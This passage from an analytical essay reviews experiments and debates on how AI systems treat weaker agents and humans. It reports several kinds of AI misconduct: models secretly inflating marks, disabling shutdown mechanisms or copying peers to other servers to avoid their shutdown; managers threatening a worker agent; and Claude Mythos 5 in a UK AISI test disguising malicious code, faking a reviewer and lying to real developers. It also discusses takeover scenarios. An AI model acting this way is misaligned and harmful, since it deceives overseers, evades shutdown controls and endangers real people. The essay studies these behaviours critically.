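The results for the first two models support the argument. Their average rate rises from 15 per cent under the socialist rules to 51 per cent under the federal ones, a gap of 36 points, while the two models' averages differ by 26 points. But when the four Qwen models are included, the rate varies more by model than by constitution. Model averages range from 23 to 100 per cent, while constitution averages range only from 57 to 74 per cent.

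Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru set aside models at or near 100 per cent because, in their view, a sufficiently capable model under weak constraints can overwhelm any set of rules. That explanation is doubtful, because the model that reached 100 per cent everywhere is small and far less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also responded differently to the same rules, with GPT-5-mini most corrupt under the communist constitution and Claude under the federal one. Most of the percentages are multiples of ten, so each probably rests on about ten runs, and differences of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance.

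Rules seem to matter most for models without a strong tendency in either direction. GPT-5 never preserved the pool as a king with no limit on what it could take, but always did as a boss who could take no more than $30. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, Grok contributed to the common fund 16 per cent of the time without a manager and every time when a manager could punish it. Changing the rules often made little difference to models with a strong tendency. GPT-4o-mini destroyed the pool both as a king and as a boss, though more slowly as a boss, and Claude managers hardly ever threatened Atlas, whatever their title. Human studies found something similar when researchers measured people's character before giving them power.

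### An overseer nobody can see

Many commercial systems have a coordinating agent that directs other agents without their knowledge. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested groups of five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an open leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. The hidden coordinator could edit the other agents' messages and resend them as changes in team policy. In each of 365 runs, a group either reviewed a software design or discussed life in a facility whose automated manager made increasingly abusive demands and finally told them to expel someone into freezing weather.

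Each agent could speak publicly or write a private monologue. In groups with extensive ethical instructions, hidden coordinators used 44 per cent of their actions for monologue, compared with 22 per cent for open leaders and 11 per cent for the hidden coordinators' workers. Both kinds of leader referred to other agents as individuals less often than their workers did, and hidden coordinators did so less than half as often. Fukui calls this withdrawal "dissociation", a term from psychiatry.

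A person in charge who stops noticing subordinates as individuals may well become callous towards them, so this result is worth following up. But Fukui measured these tendencies by counting actions and keywords, not by observing how the coordinator treated anyone. The hidden coordinator's instructions also said that the others did not know it existed, so keeping quiet in public was part of its job. A cooperative character called Emma always led the group, so some of the differences between leaders and workers may have come from Emma's personality.

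The quality of the work appeared unaffected. Whatever their structure, groups found at least one of three planted errors in all 125 reviews of a faulty design. Fukui concludes that anyone who checked only the output would have missed the changes in the agents. But the keyword scoring also recorded hits in all 60 reviews of a clean design, so a perfect score is not strong evidence that the agents worked equally well.

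### Models that protected each other

Some models use their power over another model to protect it. Researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models jobs in which honest work would lead to another model's shutdown, such as marking its performance. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that all seven sometimes protected the other model by inflating its marks, disabling its shutdown mechanism, or copying it to another server. They most often protected partners they had worked well with, but also protected some that had been uncooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and call the shutdown unethical, while the others mostly acted in secret.

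This seems to contradict the threats against Atlas, especially since GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. But a manager can threaten a worker without aiming to have it shut down, as parents sometimes threaten to leave a dawdling child behind. The office managers used threats to get something from Atlas and never had to act on them. The models in the California study had nothing to gain from the other model's shutdown, and their own work would have caused it. A model might readily bully another to get a task done and still avoid destroying it.

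The models' protection of their peers is weak evidence of sympathy, just as the threats are weak evidence of malice. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, says the team was describing an outcome, not claiming that the models had a real motive to protect their peers. The models might have been imitating human loyalty, playing a role, or applying their safety training about avoiding harm too broadly. Critics also suggested that the models may have recognised the situation as a simulation.

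### A real person as the target

In July 2026, AI agents targeted people outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well the agents could break into computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise.

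*Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from iTnews, reports that the agent disguised malicious code as an ordinary bug fix and created a fake reviewer to vouch for it. It then emailed the project's developers, pressing them to accept the code. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and quietly substituted a new version. The developers never accepted the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Mythos 5 had no authority over these people, but it could hurt them, and they were an obstacle to its goal.

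In a further investigation published on 23 October 2026, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 explicitly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. Several times the model wrote that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Its reasoning about what to do next hardly ever took the harm into account.

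Other capable models were much less likely to begin the attack from the same position. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

The replays could mean that Mythos 5 cared too little about the person, or that it never believed the person was real. They can't settle which, because under either explanation, telling the model that the target was real would change nothing. In the original run, the model at one point concluded in its reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In the replays, it often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. That conclusion was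 convenient, since it let the model carry on with its task. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

### Acting, testing and suffering

When a model mistreats another agent in an experiment, it may be playing a role, responding to what it takes to be a test, or treating the other agent as something that can't suffer. Each possibility weakens the evidence that models tend to abuse power.

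Acting is the most likely explanation for the prison guards' behavior and the least likely for the kings', because the kings behaved the same way without their titles. Even if a model behaves badly only when it thinks a scenario is fictional, the incident with Mythos 5 shows why this is still a concern. An agent that can't reliably tell fiction from reality may act out its role on real people.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well to make a good impression, which would make models look kinder in experiments than they are. It might also do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real, which would make them look harsher. DeepSeek's threats are more consistent with the second possibility, but 10 conversations with one model are too few to establish which is more common. The effect may also vary between models, so researchers can't adjust every result by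 the same amount.

The most serious limit is that no one is known to suffer. If a model thinks Atlas can't suffer, its threats can't show that it is callous. Believing that the victim was in pain affected how Milgram's participants behaved. To find callousness in a model, researchers need a victim that the model believes can be hurt, as AISI tried to provide in its replays.

Seyedin and colleagues varied what they told agents about the other players in a game. Five of the six models cooperated at almost the same rate whether they believed they were playing with people, AI systems or a mixture. This is weak evidence that the models would treat people no better than they treat one another, because these agents were already cooperating at least 96 per cent of the time and could hardly have cooperated more. The game also involved contributing to a common fund, so it provides little evidence about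 how a manager would treat someone it believed could feel pain.

### What would count as cruelty?

In most of these experiments, the model gains something by mistreating others, so they measure exploitation or something close to it. None shows a model that wants others to suffer, but most were not designed to reveal one. The table lists the kind of conduct each experiment measures best and what a model could have done that would have suggested cruelty.

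| Test | Closest kind of conduct | What would have pointed to cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Guard and prisoner | Verbal hostility with no clear motive | Tormenting a prisoner who had already obeyed |
| Atlas and its manager | Coercion for the sake of a task, as in exploitation | More threats after Atlas had agreed to do the work |
| King and peasants | Exploitation, with indifference to the peasants' losses | Giving up earnings on purpose to leave the peasants with less |
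| Elected manager | Instrumental power-seeking | Paying to punish workers who had contributed everything |
| Simulated governments | Abuse of office for advantage | Harming others when it brought no advantage |
| Hidden coordinator | Inattention to individuals, a possible first step to callousness | Editing messages to distress workers with no benefit to the task |
| Attack on real developers | Callousness, or a false belief that nobody was real | Continuing to harass them after getting the protected information |

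Atlas never agrees to do the work, so we can't tell whether its manager would have stopped threatening it if it had. A king that empties the pool in the first round gives up earnings and leaves the peasants with less, but it could be acting out of short-sightedness or spite. The game with elected managers is more promising because a manager has to spend its own tokens to punish. If a manager kept punishing workers who already contributed all they had, neither greed nor a wish to deter free-riders would explain the punishment.

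A more direct test would be to give a model two equally easy ways to get a refusing worker back to its task, one painless and one that the model believes would cause the worker pain, and see which it chooses.

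## Would powerful digital minds have reasons to treat the weak well?

The AI managers that threatened Atlas seem to have done it to get a small task finished, without wanting to hurt it. A digital mind like that might treat a worker well for practical reasons too, if the worker had something to offer or could cause trouble when mistreated. These reasons weaken as the gap in power grows. The weak must then rely on the concern of the powerful, or on institutions that restrain them.

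### When force pays better than trade

Suppose the archive worker produces 10 units of value a day. The overseer can give the worker 4 units in exchange for its consent and keep 6. Or it can force the worker to keep working, use 1 unit to keep it running, and keep 9. But a forced worker may sabotage the archive, and the overseer would then lose 20 units.

| Overseer's choice | Average daily gain if sabotage has a 25% chance | Average daily gain if sabotage has a 5% chance |
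|---|---|---|
| Pay the worker | 6 | 6 |
| Force the worker | 4 | 8 |

In the example, the overseer gains more by using force whenever the chance of sabotage is below 15 per cent. The example assumes that the overseer cares only about its own gain, that it knows the chance of sabotage, that a forced worker produces as much as a willing one, and that no outsider will punish the overseer. Few human masters have met all four conditions, but an overseer that can edit its worker or restore an earlier copy of it comes close to meeting them.

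A weak worker may not even be worth exploiting. If a new program could produce 12 units a day on the same hardware, also at a running cost of 1, the overseer would gain even more by deleting the worker and running the new program instead.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply similar reasoning to humans and AI systems whose goals conflict. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 units. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would get more from peace than from attacking each other. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on assuming that a successful attack is worth more than peace.

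Trade could give both sides a reason not to attack. If courts enforced contracts between humans and AIs, and each side earned 3 units per deal, then after 1,667 deals each would have more than the 5,000 units it could have won by attacking. This assumes that later gains count as much as immediate ones and that trade lasts. If trade had a fixed chance of breaking down after each deal, that chance would have to be below about 0.06 per cent for trade to earn more than attacking on average.

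Salib and Goldstein are writing about AI of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. A much more powerful AI might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. But Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could stay useful for a long time because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that was better than humans at everything might hire them for the same reason.

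Whether a powerful digital mind would have reason to treat humans well depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it can gain by leaving some work to humans, who don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, humans compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the same objection using the example of horses. Comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the cost of its hay. It also did not lead Europeans to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land, since the land could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners might sell.

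There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But much of this research concerns states or communities that could do each other serious damage, so it is weak evidence about parties as unequal as the overseer and its worker.

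### Farmed animals

Humans already have almost complete control over billions of creatures that can't bargain or retaliate. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, and many of them spend their lives in cages or crowded sheds. Salib and Goldstein point out that this treatment is legal and common, and that many consumers will pay only a little to prevent it.

Very little of this harm is cruelty in the strict sense. A farmer who keeps a sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in gains nothing from her distress, and would be just as happy with a contented sow at the same cost. Egg producers have long killed male chicks on the day they hatch because males don't lay eggs. When Germany banned the practice from 2022, hatcheries could comply by testing eggs before the chicks developed, and nobody in the business seems to have regretted the end of the killing itself. Some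 farm and slaughterhouse workers do beat animals for fun or in anger, but animals would still be kept in cages if the beatings stopped.

The treatment of farmed animals is good evidence that exploitation and callousness can cause enormous suffering without malice. It also shows that some concern for the weak may not be enough to prevent that suffering. Many people who eat factory-farmed pork love their dogs and would be upset to watch a pig suffer.

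The comparison only partly fits captive uploads. An upload could describe its suffering, remember its family and ask for a lawyer, so a human owner would find it harder to ignore than a pig. But the owner could mute it, and abuse inside a computer is easy to hide. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that digital minds may therefore need something like the services that protect children from abuse. They add that consent would not always protect digital minds, because an unusually compliant one could agree to bad terms and then copy itself into a vast exploited underclass.

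Engineered AI may be in a worse position than uploads or pigs. A pig has a brain and pain behaviour much like ours, but nobody knows whether a language model can suffer, and its developers can train it to say that it is content. Anyone who profits from its work has an incentive to discount the possibility that it can suffer.

The comparison is weakest for people in the power of AI. Farmers keep pigs alive because they want their bodies, but a powerful AI may have no use for human bodies or work. People might then be more like wild animals on land that somebody wants to build on. An AI would be unlikely to farm them, but they could lose what they need to live.

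### A very small share of a very large fortune

An AI civilisation that collected most of the Sun's energy could spare humans by giving up very little of it. Yudkowsky calculates that the sunlight reaching Earth is about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. For Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion, the same share would be $77. But Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich; he would have to want to. Similarly, an AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss for their sake.

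Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that AI might well care somewhat about humans. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024) reproduces at length the exchange with Soares in which he gave his reasons. He argued that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. He estimates that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the wishes of any weak agents that existed. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were confident that AI would devote less than a trillionth, and asked why it should be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we can observe.

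Christiano also gave some reasons to expect a little kindness. The more unrelated preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. A mind that gives away a trillionth of what it has loses hardly any competitive advantage. Developers also train AI to imitate people, who are often kind, and to seem kind itself. Christiano was arguing against near-certainty that an AI takeover would kill everyone, but he still put the chance that it would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

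A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times as much energy as humanity now uses. That is less than the sunlight Earth receives, but a billionth would be about twice as much.

Yudkowsky's essay was also posted as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, where a commenter complained that it attacked a weak argument and ignored Christiano's. Shulman had said he agreed with Christiano's argument almost in full. Yudkowsky had written that he was refuting only the claim that AI would leave humans alone because the solar system is big, so his essay gives no reason to think that AI would lack the slight concern Christiano describes.

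Competition is a more serious problem. Christiano accepts that if developers trained an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness was a handicap, it would stop being kind. Rival AIs might also use so much energy that they overheated the Earth, and protecting people from that could take far more than a trillionth of anyone's resources. But a patient AI could compete as hard as its rivals until its position was secure, and then be kind.

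Even if Christiano is right, slight concern would protect people who are merely in the way much better than captives who are useful. In the archive example, when the chance of sabotage is 5 per cent, the overseer earns 2 units a day more by forcing the worker than by paying it. If force leaves the worker 10 units worse off, the overseer would choose to pay only if it weighed the worker's losses at least a fifth as heavily as its own, so a weight of one millionth would not change its choice. Christiano says that people kill cows when doing so meaningfully helps them achieve something else, and an overseer with only slight concern for the worker might likewise keep forcing it to work.

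*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes the middle position that AIs who care slightly about human welfare would keep humanity alive but never give it back any real power. It compares this to people's current efforts to preserve endangered species. Animals in a well-run reserve may live comfortably, but they have no say if the owners change their minds.

### Kept alive, but altered

Soares's main objection was that an AI could care about humans in a way that did them no good. He called Christiano's kind of concern "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" carried too much baggage. He argued that there are many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences, and that many of them would turn out badly for humans. If an AI granted people's wishes, for example, only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. It is also unclear what satisfying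 a baby's preferences would involve, or whether the baby should grow up.

Soares doubted that humans were kind in the required sense either. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply giving them what they wanted. A powerful mind that cares a little about the weak may care more about what it could turn them into. For example, an overseer that edited its worker to love sorting archives might believe it was being kind.

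Christiano replied that when ordinary people find that someone hates their help, they try to help in another way. Noticing that people don't want to die doesn't require a perfect theory of human preferences. Soares answered that people might agree to each change in a series and end up as something they would have refused to become at the start. This is a good objection to the idea that consent is enough, but it describes a different outcome from the one Soares had been defending. He acknowledged this and said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with unplanned goals would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

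Oliver Habryka, who also took part, expected kindness to break down as a mind became more powerful and thought harder about it. A mind that began by caring about existing creatures might decide that it had no special reason to favour them over better ones it could create. He thought he might reach that conclusion himself. Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect, but neither man could point to a mind that had reflected that much.

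*Niceness is unnatural* adds that human kindness has many specific details that would probably be different in another mind. Power might corrupt such a mind too, but in a way that people had not learned to guard against. This is less of a worry for an upload, because an accurate copy would keep the details of human kindness.

### When sharing human values is not enough

A digital mind could care about everyone's welfare and still neglect biological humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. A digital mind might need no house, food or medicine. It could run so much faster than a brain that it lived a thousand years in one year of computer time. Its designers might also make it capable of more intense or longer-lasting pleasure.

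Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That energy could then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. If both kinds of life are equally good and nothing else matters, the energy should go to the digital minds. The same reasoning applies every month. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, would say humans should hand over everything and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful.

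Most people aren't utilitarians, but more ordinary principles have similar implications. If every mind had an equal right to a basic income and to have children, digital minds could copy themselves until each income was too small to feed a human. If every mind also had a vote, digital minds could outvote humans on how to respond.

Digital minds could neglect humans in this way without being callous, because they would give human suffering its full weight but find that other needs outweighed it. Decent uploads could do this as easily as engineered AI. People already make similar decisions when a health service refuses to pay for a very expensive drug, but they seldom apply this reasoning to whole groups. Most societies spend heavily on elderly and disabled people without asking whether the money would produce more happiness elsewhere, so minds that shared human values might support humans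 in the same way.

Coexistence would be more likely if supporting humans took only a small part of what digital minds owned. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans would be at least as rich as they are now if total resources grew 10,000-fold, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could achieve far more growth than that.

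It would also help if digital minds valued things besides total welfare, such as gratitude to the people who made them, loyalty to their ancestors or respect for existing property. Humans and digital minds might live under separate governments, with humans keeping the Earth and digital minds settling elsewhere. If they shared a government, it would need limits on copying or a rule that copies share a vote.

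The hardest condition is that the arrangement must last after humans lose the power to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it. They recognise that people may object to designing a mind's preferences so that it will agree to an arrangement. The proposal would also work only if the designers succeeded and the minds did not later change.

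### Law

Legal rights are the most familiar protection for the weak, but they can be fragile when the powerful have to give something up to honor them. Salib and Goldstein consider a ban on deleting AIs or changing their goals. With their original numbers, the ban could make obedience worth 1,500 to the AIs, more than the 1,000 they would get from fighting, and still leave humans with 3,500. But if winning an attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could leave the AIs with more than 1,000 and humans with more than 3,000. Even if both sides stood to gain, the AIs might doubt that humans would keep a promise that cost them money. If AI became the stronger side, humans would have the same reason to doubt its promises.

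Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, because both sides gain from trade. Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often can't vote where they do business, yet courts enforce their contracts, and few governments tax them so heavily that those contracts become worthless. But mutual benefit does not always protect people. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of rich merchants accused of secretly practising Judaism, even though this drove away trade the country needed.

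Law can also protect the strong from accusations by the weak. Slave states in the American South had laws against killing slaves, but their courts generally did not let Black witnesses testify against white defendants. A law against tormenting digital workers would protect them just as little if the only witness was a worker that the overseer could edit. The simulations with AI office-holders suggest that even good rules may restrain only some minds.

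The speed of digital minds could also endanger humans. If a society of digital minds ran 1,000 times faster than humans and had one war, revolution or mass seizure of property per century of its own time, a human would live through one about every five weeks, or some 800 in an 80-year life. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human safety would require far more stable institutions than any in history. They think AI could provide such stability through "treaty bots", digital minds built to enforce an agreement permanently. Treaty bots could protect minority rights, but they could enforce a tyrant's rule just as faithfully.

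### Bargains among the powerful

Powerful minds might protect the weak to protect themselves. An AI that helped seize human property would set a precedent that a stronger AI might later use against it. International politics offers some support for this. Many tiny states survive beside neighbours that could easily conquer them, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of much stronger countries drove it out. Those countries also cared about Kuwait's oil, so respect for borders was not their only motive.

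But the powerful can also agree to respect one another and nobody else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments and a few others negotiated rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present. The agreement helped them avoid fighting one another, and Leopold II won recognition for his claim to the Congo. AI systems might just as easily exclude humans from such agreements, and the better they were at making agreements, the easier it would be to divide what humans owned among themselves. Shulman and Bostrom make a related criticism of moral theories based on bargaining, arguing that giving each party weight according to its bargaining power comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right.

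### Moral reflection

A mind that thought carefully about ethics might conclude that it should not mistreat anyone, however weak. The abolition of slavery is the best historical evidence that moral argument can overcome profit. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, while it was still profitable, and then spent decades using its navy against other countries' slave ships. Hundreds of thousands of Britons who had never met a slave signed petitions for abolition. However, enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, and the revolution in Haiti and the 1831 rebellion in Jamaica made slavery look dangerous as well as wrong, but a digital worker under complete control could not rebel.

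People have also used reflection to excuse abuses of power. Educated slaveholders, for example, wrote books arguing that slavery was good for the enslaved. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone who wants to defend special privileges for humans over digital minds to first examine the discredited doctrines that people once used to justify oppressing other humans. A digital mind could make the same mistake about humans and defend it with better arguments than people did.

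Farmed animals are a harder test of moral reflection than slavery, because animals, unlike enslaved people, can't argue their case or revolt. The philosopher Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and many philosophers now accept that factory farming is wrong. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012, but world meat production has roughly tripled since 1975.
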